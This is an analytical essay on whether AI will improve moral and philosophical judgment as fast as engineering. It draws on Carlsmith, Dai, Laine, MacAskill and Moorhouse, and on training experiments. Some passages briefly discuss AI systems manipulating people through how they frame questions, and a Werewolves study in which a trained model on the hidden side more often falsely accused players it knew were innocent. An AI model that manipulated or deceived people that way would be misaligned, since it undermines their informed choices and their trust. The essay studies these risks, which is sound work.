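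Some people think that philosophy's difficulty is partly a matter of definition. Physics and logic were once branches of philosophy, and they became separate subjects when people found good methods for them, so philosophy is always left with the questions that still lack a method. Dai is then right almost by definition, but people can still find methods for some of these questions, and AI might help. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* tries to supply part of the missing account. It identifies philosophical reasoning with the ability to break a system or a set of data into valid parts, and proposes formalising the procedures behind that ability. This might help with a question like what counts as a species, where a good division makes the data easier to describe. It is harder to see how it would help the managers of the compensation fund, who can divide the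 villagers by wealth or by land lost and describe them well either way.

### The comparison with chess

Perhaps people can recognise good philosophy even if they can't produce it. If so, they might leave the producing to AI systems and do the checking themselves.

Chess is the standard example of why this might fail. A finished sudoku is quick to check, but to check that a chess move is the best one available, a player has to compare it with every other move, considering every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, and a player could find the best one by checking each in turn, so finding the best move is at most about thirty times as hard as checking it. For chess on boards of any size, computer scientists put both tasks in the same class (EXPTIME-complete), and no method can do either in a practical time once the board is large enough.

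Philosophical argument may have the same structure. In a good argument, every objection has a reply, every objection to that reply has a further reply, and so on. With thirty options at each turn, six turns of chess allow 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences of moves. A philosopher has no complete list of possible objections, and the argument need not stop after six turns.

Defenders of easy checking reply that a player who believes a move is best only because she has tried all the others hasn't learned anything she can use in another position. Likewise, they argue, nobody should yet act on a moral conclusion that rests only on an endless exchange of objections and replies. They challenge the other side to name any useful knowledge that isn't now far easier to verify than it was to acquire.

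It is hard to think of a conclusion in science or mathematics that was slow to reach and now seems obvious, but has no quick test. Morality may contain some. Nearly everyone now finds it obvious that slavery is wrong, but people took a very long time to reach that view, and they didn't find a quick test for it. Someone raised in a slave-owning society would have found the opposite just as obvious.

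Chess also shows that AI can become superhuman at something even when checking each step is hard. Chess programs usually can't prove that their moves are the best ones, but they improved because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and better players win more often. Prewitt (2024) argues in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* that players who learn from chess engines can be sure the engines are better than they are, because the game has fixed rules and an objective result. A moral argument has no comparable final result, which is a bigger problem for training than the difficulty of checking any single step.

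### Three classes of work

A lot of work falls between chess and moral argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts it by how people evaluate it, in an essay about using AI to automate *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He distinguishes three classes:

- *Number-go-up* work has a precise metric, such as how well a model predicts the next word in a text.
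- *Normal science* raises vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what the results mean. But researchers can make predictions, run more experiments and check the mathematics.
- *Conceptual research* includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate. People think about a question, argue about it and come to a view, but they never get to see the answer.

Research judgment belongs mostly to normal science, and value judgment to conceptual research. Carlsmith thinks that humans have evaluated normal science well and conceptual research fairly poorly, with widespread and long-lasting disagreements about the latter. These disagreements are some evidence that people evaluate conceptual research badly, although they would also last if everyone evaluated the arguments well but wanted different things. Because conceptual research doesn't require waiting for experiments,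 Carlsmith doesn't conclude that it will necessarily be harder to automate in practice.

He also has a plan for getting from one class to the next. Developers would first automate the normal-science part of alignment research, because people can judge its quality. They would then have many automated researchers work on the problem of evaluation itself, which the researchers could approach in two ways.

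One approach is to get better at judging the work. The automated researchers could compare ways of helping a human judge, such as splitting a hard question into easier ones or having AI systems argue both sides. They could run these comparisons on questions with known answers and hope the lessons apply to philosophy as well. The other approach is to examine the system that produced the work. Researchers could study its behaviour and internal workings to predict how it will act when nobody can check its answers. If they understand why it reasons carefully and honestly about chemistry, they might have grounds to trust its reasoning about ethics.

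In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a similar plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several highly capable AI systems that reason in different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple theories. The developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers in fields like mathematics and forecasting, then ask the best performers about philosophy.

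Both plans depend on good reasoning carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, and both proponents admit it might not. Carlsmith accepts that experiments on evaluation are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where researchers have less to check answers against. Bentham's Bulldog points out that getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and a good forecasting record wouldn't show that a system has them.

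Either plan could plausibly give the compensation fund an adviser that gets its facts right, doesn't flatter the managers and notices when they contradict themselves. That would be a big improvement on most committees. But two such advisers could still disagree about whether lost land matters more than poverty, and neither plan includes a test that would show which is right.

### Substitutes for a verifier

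Even if nothing can show whether a value judgment is right or wrong, people can check whether it has the features a good judgment should have. Prewitt thinks such tests will never show anything worth taking seriously, because whoever designs one must first take a position on what goodness or beauty is. This claim is too strong, because a test can show that a judgment is bad without showing which judgment would be good.

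Consistency is the easiest thing to check. Suppose an AI adviser compares ten compensation plans in pairs. The 45 comparisons can come out in 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways. Only about 3.6 million of these (10!) give a consistent ranking. The rest contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A program can therefore reject nearly every random set of answers instantly, but it will accept all 3.6 million rankings, including pairs that are exact opposites.

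Comparing answers across cases can also expose faults, such as when an adviser changes its advice because someone swapped the names of the two villages. Training on consistency alone is riskier. Bentham's Bulldog notes that careful reflection may only make beliefs more coherent, leaving someone who starts with mistaken beliefs still mistaken.

Agreement among trained judges is stronger evidence only if the judges are better than chance and don't all share the same mistakes. If 101 judges independently answer a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, even though the judges will agree with each other just as much.

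Bentham's Bulldog proposes that the judges grade the quality of the reasoning instead of the conclusion, to reduce the effect of their own opinions. Human philosophers would grade AI systems this way until some systems surpassed them, and those systems would then grade the next generation. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, as most readers of Derek Parfit can. It may not lead to a single answer, because the ideal Kantian might reason just as well as the ideal utilitarian. The first round of grading also lacks a single standard, since analytic and phenomenological philosophers sometimes refuse to count each other's work as philosophy.

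In a podcast on handing important decisions to AI, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Another worry discussed in the episode was that judges might reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Many educated people once found opposition to slavery weird, for example.

Structured debate makes better use of the judge's time. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who has won. In the chess example, the judge would follow one line of six moves instead of 729 million, because each side has a reason to show her the other's worst mistake. As with the contractor's code, this works well for finding specific mistakes. In a debate about the compensation fund, one side might discover that the plan leaves out tenants who farmed land they didn't own. But once the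 facts are settled, the judge still has to weigh land against poverty, and the debate shows only which side she finds more convincing. Judges may also lack the knowledge to follow the argument. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it.

Developers could instead train a model to imitate the best human reasoners. Carlsmith imagines a top researcher called Bob. Developers would have a shortcut to expert-level research if a model trained on enough of Bob's work matched its quality, and if they could trust the model to act like Bob on questions where they can't check the results. They could test the model by withholding some of Bob's essays from training and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusions for the same reasons.

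Dai describes what such a model might miss. He divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: thinking of new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and being changed by them, so that a person later thinks of different ideas and evaluates them differently. He thinks a model might learn to evaluate fairly well. But examples of people having truly new ideas are rare, and the gradual change happens in people's heads and isn't recorded in training data. A model that had learned only to evaluate might agree with Bob's current views but not with the views he would have come to hold after another ten years.

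One of Dai's readers suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning, improving them, and checking them against each other and against human reasoning that wasn't used to develop them. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on conclusions that were acceptable under most of the models. Dai thought this riskier than giving a group of excellent thinkers a safe place to work without time pressure. Even a perfect imitation of Bob would have Bob's blind spots, and all the models could fail on a whole class of philosophical problems that nobody would test for, because nobody would know yet that it existed.

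The last substitute comes closest to a real verifier: an AI system could predict which decision a person will still endorse in a year, after she has heard the objections and lived with the results. Someone can then ask her whether she does, which shows whether the prediction was right, as with a sales forecast, but the feedback is even slower. This test measures endorsement, and people also come to endorse things because they are tired or because everyone around them does.

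The predictions can also change what they are supposed to predict. Prewitt's main worry is that people will defer to an AI system more as its predictions of their moral views improve, until their views drift towards its answers. Suppose the system correctly predicts a proportion *p* of the verdicts that people reach on their own, and a proportion *d* of people simply adopt its answer. Then

measured accuracy = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

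If *p* is 70% and nobody defers, the system scores 70%. It scores 85% if half of the people defer and 97% if 90% do, even though it hasn't improved. Researchers can partly avoid this by recording people's verdicts before they see the system's answer. That gets harder if people have already absorbed the system's views from friends, schools and newspapers.

### Moral truth and reflection

How much feedback value judgment lacks depends on what would make a value judgment right, which is a question in metaethics that no experiment can settle.

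Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, people can be mistaken about the compensation fund just as they can be about the age of the universe. A judge or reward model that scores moral answers then has a real error rate, but nobody can measure it, because that would require moral questions whose right answers are already known. Realism also makes agreement between very different reasoners more valuable, since the truth would be a good explanation for it. But under realism, a whole society could still agree on a false moral claim and never discover the mistake.

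Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, because people seem to know many things that they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't come into existence five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason without selecting for skill at philosophy, and some philosophical knowledge came with it, so the same might happen with AI. Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. However, the analogy is weaker for most moral questions that call for deliberation, because people disagree about them, unlike the age of the universe, and the evidence that humans know the answers is weakest where they disagree.

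If there are no moral truths, value judgment isn't missing any feedback about them. On this view, two villagers who know all the facts and still disagree want different things, rather than seeking the same answer. They need to bargain, vote or compromise, and AI could help by searching for an offer that both would accept. Forethought's interview with Dai discussed the related question of whether a good future needs people's philosophical views to converge at all, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

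This doesn't make it safe to leave the thinking to AI. In the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, the reader who recommended building a company also suspected that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Another reader answered that this would make the work harder to delegate. A smarter system might discover a correct method if one exists, but otherwise people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand over to smarter systems.

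An intermediate view is that a value is right for someone if she would accept it after reflecting under good conditions. Feedback seems most promising on this view. Bentham's Bulldog argues that moral questions would then be easier for AI, because what people would care about in other circumstances is a question of fact. Asking a villager what she thinks after a year of reflection would imperfectly measure the right answer itself, rather than just a proxy for it.

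Someone has to define "good conditions" by deciding how long she reflects, whom she talks to, in what order she hears the arguments and what counts as manipulation. Different choices may lead her to different conclusions, and people have no agreed test for which choices are correct. Looking back won't settle the question either, because people tend to see a change in values as progress if it led to the values they now hold.

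So this view still requires value judgment, but moves much of it into the choice of a procedure. That may help, since people who disagree about an outcome can sometimes agree on a fair way to decide it. But the feedback would be slow. A villager who needs a year to reflect gives feedback only once a year, and a faster AI system can't shorten that year without changing the conditions under which she reflects.

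## Arguments that AI could speed up deliberation as much

The claim that AI speeds up execution more than value judgment is true only if the gap between technology and moral thinking grows faster with AI than it would have without it. There are several arguments that it won't, including that AI will be good at value judgment even without a verifier, that people can put off the hardest judgments, and that they will pay for better ones.

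### Moral reasoning as part of general ability

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including sermons, court rulings, advice columns and family arguments. To predict this text well, a model has to learn how people reason about right and wrong, much as it learns grammar. It doesn't need to be given an ethical theory or a set of correct answers. Philosophy may also offer AI more room for improvement than engineering does, because humans may be only barely capable of it. Many animals solve practical problems, but only humans do philosophy.

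Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) divides the problem into capability and disposition. "Human-like philosophy" is the kind that people would endorse on reflection, and Carlsmith is mostly interested in how to extend a familiar concept to an unfamiliar case. For example, people know roughly what honesty requires of a shopkeeper, but much less about what it requires of a system that can predict how each customer will react to every possible wording. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks that advanced AI will probably have the capability by default, because a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at philosophy.

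That is nearly true by definition, and it leaves the timing open. A system could be far better than people at engineering for years before it was better at everything, and the capability version of the claim requires only such a gap. Carlsmith accepts that timing matters. If people need good philosophical help from the systems that come before superintelligence, developers may have to put special effort into teaching those systems philosophy.

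Carlsmith sees disposition as the harder part. An AI system might know which kinds of persuasion people would object to on reflection, and use them anyway. Developers face a similar difficulty whenever they want honest work from a capable system and can't easily check it, but he thinks the difficulty may be worse in ethics, in two ways.

First, there may be no objectively correct way to extend people's moral practices to a new case, such as using pigs in medical experiments. People may still care about extending them in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is. Alien species would plausibly converge on methods for judging whether a new technology is safe, but they needn't converge on how to extend moral practices. An AI could therefore become very good at reasoning in general without learning to reason about ethics as people would want.

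Second, ethics gets even less feedback than other conceptual research. Developers can practise evaluating long-range forecasts on short-range ones, and they can test arguments about the safety of a dangerous system on a less dangerous one, but they have no such substitute in ethics.

An earlier version of this dispute predates language models that could hold much of a conversation. *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) argued that an AI system that infers people's values from their behaviour would have to do moral philosophy exactly as a human would, and do it well. A commenter who had worked on these systems doubted that many people saw moral philosophy as a separate activity that would benefit less from AI. The commenter expected AI assistants to help with essentially all tasks, including working out the far-reaching consequences of a decision and knowing when to keep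 options open. Wei Dai replied that this was what worried him. He said computers had so far helped most with the activities that people understood best in mathematical terms, such as scientific computation, proofs and chess, and he expected moral philosophy to be one of the last to benefit.

Dai's pattern no longer holds in one respect. Language models can now write a passable sermon even though nobody understands sermons in mathematical terms, so AI can evidently learn an activity that people can't define. But Dai also doubted that people could recognise a correct answer to questions about their values, and the success of language models doesn't remove that doubt.

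### Many arguments at once

Even an AI that is mediocre at moral reasoning might help a great deal if there were enough copies of it. A committee deciding how to divide a compensation fund for people displaced by a dam might hear a dozen submissions. AI systems could write hundreds of arguments for each plan, criticize every one, and search records in any language for similar past resettlements.

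The number of AI copies could also grow quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems that can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold each year. This is because the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount each system needs falls to about a tenth. If AI could do the work of one ethics department this year, on that trend it could do the work of 625 in two years.

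AI could also make better use of people's time. Philosophers often test a principle by applying it to particular cases. When the principle conflicts with their intuition about a case, they revise one or the other, aiming for a fit between the two that they call *reflective equilibrium*. If a villager needs 30 seconds to say what would be fair in one case, she would need 83 hours to judge 10,000 cases. An AI system could go through all 10,000, find the 50 on which the leading compensation plans disagree most, and show her only those, which she could judge in 25 minutes. That would make this part of deliberation 200 times faster, even though it seemed to depend entirely on human speed.

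However, more arguments stop helping once they repeat each other. Suppose a model could generate 50 considerations about the fund, and each argument it writes covers one of them at random. On average, 50 arguments would cover about 32 of the considerations, and 230 would cover nearly all of them, so a million more would add almost nothing. Even 625 ethics departments' worth of arguments would leave out any consideration the model never generates, such as the tenants who farmed land they didn't own.

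A bigger problem is that an AI system would have to choose what people see. A committee member would need about 27 hours to read a thousand arguments of 400 words each, so the system would have to summarise them, just as it had to pick the villager's 50 cases. The villager will probably come to favour need if most of her cases involve poor widows, but she may favour land if most involve families who cleared their fields by hand.

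Carlsmith points out that a capable system may be able to predict that people will answer a question differently depending on how it presents the question. Asking them which presentation they prefer may not help, because even a completely honest system would have to choose how to present that question too.

### Wisdom as stored experience

Rudolf Laine won the top prize in a competition that drew 90 essays on automating wisdom and philosophy, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Laine distinguishes two ways of reaching a good decision. *Direct optimisation* is searching through the options when the decision has to be made, as a chess program does when it works through possible moves. *Amortised optimisation* is reusing the results of earlier searches or of trial and error, as a program does when it has learned from many games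 and proposes a move immediately.

Laine thinks a big part of wisdom is amortised, meaning that people can store a good result without storing the reason for it. The Fuegians of South America made arrows using a process with 14 steps, seven tools and six materials, which no single person could have invented. In Fiji, a taboo against eating shark during pregnancy protects babies from harmful chemicals in the meat, although the people who developed the taboo knew nothing about the chemicals.

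On this account, language models start with an advantage, because training condenses much of what people have written about what worked and what failed, and a model can draw on it with relatively little searching. Laine observes that many people already use language models as a kind of wise guru, and that programmers consult them like a senior colleague who knows the best practice for every situation. If a village elder is wise because she remembers three floods and two land reforms, a model that has read about thousands of them could be wiser. A copy of the model also has everything the original learned, whereas the elder needs years to teach her grandchildren.

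Laine expects AI to be better at some things people call wisdom than at others. He thinks language models will add most to searches whose results are easy to judge, so they will automate a lot of mathematics and routine writing but less philosophy. His sense of wisdom also leaves out whether someone is trying to do right, which he regards as a matter of goals rather than mental ability, so a wise person can be wicked. A model that has stored everything people know about resettlement could help a government resettle people either fairly or cheaply, and that knowledge doesn't determine the choice between these aims.

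Faster change also makes stored results less useful. In Laine's simple mathematical model, the stock of stored results is the sum of all past effort, minus whatever has gone out of date. Suppose effort grows exponentially at a rate *g* per year, and old results lose their relevance at a rate *k* per year. The stock then works out as

stored results = 1 / (*g* + *k*) years of effort at today's level

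If *g* is 3% and *k* is 2%, the stock is worth 20 years of current effort. If everything runs ten times faster, the rates become 30% and 20%, and the stock is worth two years of current effort. Experience then matters less relative to thinking on the spot. Laine notes that young people used to ask their elders for advice, while parents today ask their children about technology.

He concludes that the value of stored results relative to new thinking falls when growth speeds up, but in his model it settles at a lower level instead of dropping to zero. He warns that the model is less useful for the period just after a very sudden jump in AI's abilities.

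How quickly the results of deliberation go out of date also depends on the question. "Hear both sides before you decide" may be good advice for centuries, but nobody has experience deciding what people owe to a digital mind that can copy itself. So language models have the least earlier human thinking to draw on for the value judgments that AI makes necessary.

Someone also has to notice when old results don't apply. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues distinguish strategies for handling a problem from *metacognitive* strategies for managing those strategies. Their examples of metacognitive strategies include intellectual humility, taking other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. A resettlement adviser needs these to see that one village is unlike any in the records. Storing more results may not be enough to make AI wise, but this doesn't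 prove that AI can't be wise, and Johnson and colleagues discuss how to build AI that has metacognitive strategies.

### Waiting for better advice

Perhaps value judgment can lag behind execution without doing much harm. If AI will eventually give good advice on values, people could leave the hardest questions until then. For example, a compensation fund could pay every family a basic sum now and wait five years to decide how to divide the rest.

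Paul Christiano defended a general version of this idea in a comment on Armstrong's post. He disagreed with the argument that humanity needed to settle many philosophical questions before building AI because it would have to lock in the answers at that point. He tentatively thought philosophical errors would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", meaning a century's worth of experience, however long that takes on the calendar. He accepted that some errors were already doing harm, such as errors about how to trade off haste against extinction risk. He also thought Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed things up, though he said he wasn't very sure of this either.

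In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov suggested that AI systems could have goals that allow philosophical questions to be worked out later. For example, a system could act on its prediction of what simulated people would conclude, so nobody would need to know the conclusion before building it.

Carlsmith takes a similar view of most philosophical questions. People have always had to act without knowing where their actions would eventually lead, and life continues even though they often get ethical questions wrong. He thinks such a mistake threatens humanity's future only if it sets humanity on the wrong course more permanently. As in his plan for automating alignment research, he would first use AI systems that don't go rogue for the easier work, then get their help with questions that need finer moral judgment.

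Waiting for better advice works only if the question stays open. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of deciding rightly today and would have an 80% chance with the advice available in five years, but each year there is a 10% chance that somebody else settles the matter badly first. The question then has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of still being open after five years, so waiting gives the government only a 47% chance of deciding rightly. In this example, it should wait only if the yearly risk is below about 5.6%.

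Speeding up the whole process wouldn't change this result. If everything ran ten times faster, the risk would build up ten times as fast, but the better advice would arrive in six months. Waiting becomes more dangerous only if events speed up more than the advice does. Christiano's case for waiting is therefore strongest if he is also right that AI's effects are fairly even.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress brings, but that people can't leave all of them to it, because some decisions will come up before good advice exists. Companies will probably build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them are conscious. Customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while developers will have reasons to train their systems to deny being sentient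 or to prefer servitude. A society that puts off deciding what it owes these systems will meanwhile treat them however suits their owners. Granting them rights too quickly could also go badly, since giving each copy a vote would give most political power to the systems that copied themselves fastest.

Other decisions have a deadline. An agreement to share power has to come before anyone pulls far ahead, because the leader would then have little reason to sign it. Slow institutions need reform before the rush begins, since reform takes time. Early choices can also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that protocols and laws from the internet's early years still shape it.

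AI could make early choices even harder to reverse. A regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of one perfectly loyal model. Two countries could make a treaty that binds their automated armies indefinitely, even if both later regret it. The case for waiting assumes people will still be free to act on better advice when it comes.

Space settlement is an example of a question that can be partly postponed. Carlsmith mentions it as an issue people might leave until they have much better AI help. MacAskill and Moorhouse want robust international agreements well in advance, because whoever reaches a star system first could probably defend it against latecomers, and the first division might then be permanent. They could both be right, because people can put off deciding who should get what, but only if they first agree that nobody may take it in the meantime.

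Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of an issue that is too urgent to postpone. Most advanced systems that people would use to improve their moral judgment could also manipulate them. Those systems therefore need a sound understanding of what counts as manipulation, and a disposition to avoid it, before anyone relies on them to work out the details.

### Paying for better judgment

Once machines can calculate and draft with little human effort, the scarce skill is knowing what to calculate and draft. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, describe prediction as assigning probabilities to outcomes and judgment as assigning values to consequences. They expect AI to raise the rewards for judgment in jobs where judgment separates the best workers from the rest. Higher rewards should lead people to train for judgment, firms to hire for it and developers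 to build tools that support it. These efforts might then speed up deliberation.

The formal model by Agrawal and colleagues shows why better tools can make judgment more valuable. They measure opportunity judgment by the probability γ that a worker spots another way to improve a piece of work. Each improvement is worth *M* after subtracting the cost of her effort, and the work ends the first time she fails to spot one. The expected value of the whole process is

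*V* = γ*M* / (1 − γ)

If *M* is 1, a worker with γ = 0.8 produces a value of 4, and a worker with γ = 0.9 produces 9. If a tool doubles *M*, the first worker produces 8 and the second 18, so the advantage of better judgment grows from 5 to 10.

Their example of payoff judgment is a doctor who has probability α of knowing which treatment suits a diagnosis. Suppose treating a correctly diagnosed patient is worth 100 and treating a wrongly diagnosed one is worth −50. If 70% of her diagnoses are right, a treatment is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50, or 55, on average. If an AI tool raises her accuracy to 90%, the treatment is worth 85. Leaving aside her effort, the tool is worth 30 per patient to a doctor who always knows the treatment (α = 1), but only 15 to one who knows it half the time. AI usually makes payoff judgment more valuable in this way, except when people cut back their own effort so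 much that the tool reduces output.

In both examples, the value of the result is an input to the model. The model doesn't cover how to decide whether a cured patient should count for 100, or whether the hospital should have treated somebody else. So it gives a good reason to expect more investment in profitable judgment, but it doesn't show that markets reward value judgment.

Companies often won't pay for deliberation that would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a power company bears only a tenth of the harm it causes by flooding the wrong valley. A review that would prevent $10 million of harm saves the company $1 million, so it won't pay more than that, even though society would still gain if the review cost $5 million. Cheaper engineering might let the company build ten dams instead of one. It would then pay well for advice on which ten valleys would be most profitable, but people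 not yet born couldn't pay for advice on how to protect their interests.

A debating experiment that Agrawal and colleagues cite in the magazine article illustrates the same problem. In a university competition, stronger debaters were 12% more likely to win when they used generative AI, while it made little difference to weaker ones. The article treats this as AI amplifying judgment, but debaters win by convincing the judges of whichever side they are on, so the result doesn't show that AI helped anyone work out which side was right.

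Some people have good reason to pay for value judgment. A patient deciding whether to have a risky operation bears most of the consequences, so she would gain from an adviser who helps her understand what she cares about. Courts, foundations and governments also pay people to think about what is right. The incentive to pay is weakest for large collective decisions, where each person bears only a small part of the result. People and institutions spend far more on technological progress than on philosophy, and unless their priorities change, AI companies are likely to divide their efforts similarly.

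Using this argument to show that no gap will appear is also somewhat self-defeating. Judgment becomes more valuable relative to execution because execution has become plentiful and judgment hasn't. If AI sped up both equally, there would be no reason for judgment to command a premium. The argument works better as a forecast that a gap will open and that people will then spend money to narrow it. How far they can narrow it depends on what share of deliberation they can speed up by spending more.

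### The human-time remainder

Money and better AI do little to shorten the time people need to hear one another out. Suppose an engineering project and a public deliberation each take 1,000 days, and AI can speed up part of each by a factor of 50.

- For the engineering project, that part is 98% of the work. The other 2% takes 20 days at human speed, and the rest shrinks from 980 days to 19.6. The project takes 39.6 days, an overall factor of about 25.
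- For the deliberation, that part is 80%. The other 20% takes 200 days at human speed, and the rest shrinks from 800 days to 16. The deliberation takes 216 days, an overall factor of about 4.6.

The engineering work and the public's decision about whether it wants the project used to finish at the same time, but now the engineers are ready 176 days before the public has decided. These percentages are only illustrative, and the engineering figure suits software better than a dam.

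In this calculation, engineering speeds up more than deliberation even if AI judges values perfectly. If AI also finished its part of both processes instantly, the deliberation would still take 200 days, a 5-fold speedup, while the engineering would take 20, a 50-fold speedup. Engineering's speedup would then be ten times deliberation's, up from about five and a half times in the original example, so faster AI widens the gap.

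The human-time remainder is therefore a different explanation from missing feedback, and it calls for different remedies.

| Remedy | If missing feedback causes the lag | If human time causes the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to evaluate moral reasoning | Deal with the cause | Save at most the 16 days that AI's part takes |
| Faster AI | Produces more judgments that nobody can check | Widens the gap |
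| Starting the deliberation earlier | Gives people more time, but no test of their answer | Lets both processes finish together |
| Making execution wait for the decision | Prevents hasty action, but doesn't improve the judgment | Removes the gap at the cost of a delay |

Making execution wait may be less of a drawback than it seems. Even if the engineers had to wait the full 176 days, the decision and the design together would take 216 days instead of 1,000.

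Shortening the human part would help much more than speeding up the AI part. If the human share of the deliberation fell from 200 days to 100, and AI did the other 100 days of work 50 times faster, the total would fall to 118 days and the overall speedup would rise from a factor of 4.6 to about 8.5. Some of the human time is spent waiting for a turn. If 200 villagers speak for ten minutes each, one after another, the hearing lasts 33 hours. AI interviewers could talk to all of them at once and finish in ten minutes. But if each villager is also supposed to hear all the others, each must still listen for about 33 hours, unless they are willing to accept summaries instead.

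People could also remove the human part by letting AI decide. If AI judges values well and people have good reason to believe it does, they would mainly lose their own say. Without good reason to believe this, the 200 days may be their only chance to notice that the AI is wrong.

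## Whether training on checkable tasks improves judgment

If training on mathematics also made a model better at value judgments, such as weighing two villages against a city's electricity, developers wouldn't need a verifier for those judgments. Several experiments have measured how training on one kind of task changes performance on another, but most tested something easier to score than value judgment.

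### From mathematics to conversation

Developers usually use verifiers and reward models on different sets of questions, so comparing the resulting models can't show whether the questions or the rewards made the difference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. Each run started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training procedure. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model that never saw the correct answer.

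| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

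The first two scores are percentages of problems solved. For AlpacaEval 2, the model and an older one, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 open-ended requests, and an AI judge compares their answers. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for the length of its answers.

Training on mathematics with a verifier clearly improved conversation too, raising the score from 4.3 to 29.9. Most of the gain came in the first third of training, when the score reached 27.2. Using more checkable questions didn't seem to help either, since an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many scored 30.3. With chat training using a reward model, the score reached 42.4 after a third of the run and was still rising at the end.

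Some of the carry-over may have little to do with reasoning. The starting model had not been trained as an assistant, and on another conversation test about a quarter of its answers ran until they hit the length limit, compared with only 3% after mathematics training. A model that has learned to finish its answers will win more comparisons even if its advice is no wiser. Yin and colleagues also tried their method on a Llama model already trained to follow instructions. Verifier training on mathematics raised its conversation score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1.

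More surprisingly, chat training improved MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, almost as much as the 8.2 points from training on mathematics with a verifier, though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning from the human preferences it was trained on. The verifier helped more on the hardest competition problems, where the mathematics-trained model solved 14.3% and the chat-trained model 11.7%.

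Most of the improvement in this experiment didn't require a verifier. This weakens one argument for the capability version of the claim, which is that checkable tasks have a large advantage over other tasks because models need a verifier to improve at them. However, Qwen models are known to improve at mathematics even after training with random rewards, and none of the eight configurations in the main comparison used random rewards, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the content of the feedback. When the Llama model trained on mathematics, its MATH500 score rose by only 3.2 points with the verifier and 4.2 with the reward model. The verifier's advantage on hard problems might also grow in the much longer training runs that leading developers use.

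The conversation scores depend heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues used a different AI model as the judge, the mathematics-trained model scored 8.9 instead of 29.9, and the chat-trained model 21.9 instead of 61.2. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. The test also scores answers by preference, as reward-model training does, so the chat-trained model's lead is unsurprising. An answer about whether to put a parent in a nursing home could win by being warm and well organised, regardless of what it recommended.

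### Games that have a winner

Conversation can be checked automatically when it is part of a game with set rules for winning. In Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly werewolves. Everyone talks, then votes on whom to eliminate, and the rules determine who wins. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used wins and losses in three such games to train a small Qwen model. The model first imitated the winning side in 292 games played by stronger models, then learned from the results of its own games. The researchers tested it against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, on those three games and three similar ones it hadn't trained on.

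| Stage | Wins in trained games | Wins in new games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After learning from results | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After a third more training | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Some of the skill carried over to new games, but not reliably. The 54.4% comes from the best point in the main run. When He and colleagues repeated that run, the model won 51.4% of the new games early in training but only 38.1% at the point where the main run had peaked. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8%. The gains in the games used for training were much steadier.

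The trained models cooperated better. Villagers shared what they knew more often and coordinated their votes. When the model played on the hidden side, it told fewer lies that other players could disprove, but it more often accused players it knew to be innocent, doing so in 34% of its speeches compared with 22% after imitation training. Another AI model labelled these speeches, and He and colleagues counted a label only if its supporting quotation appeared in the speech. No humans checked the results.

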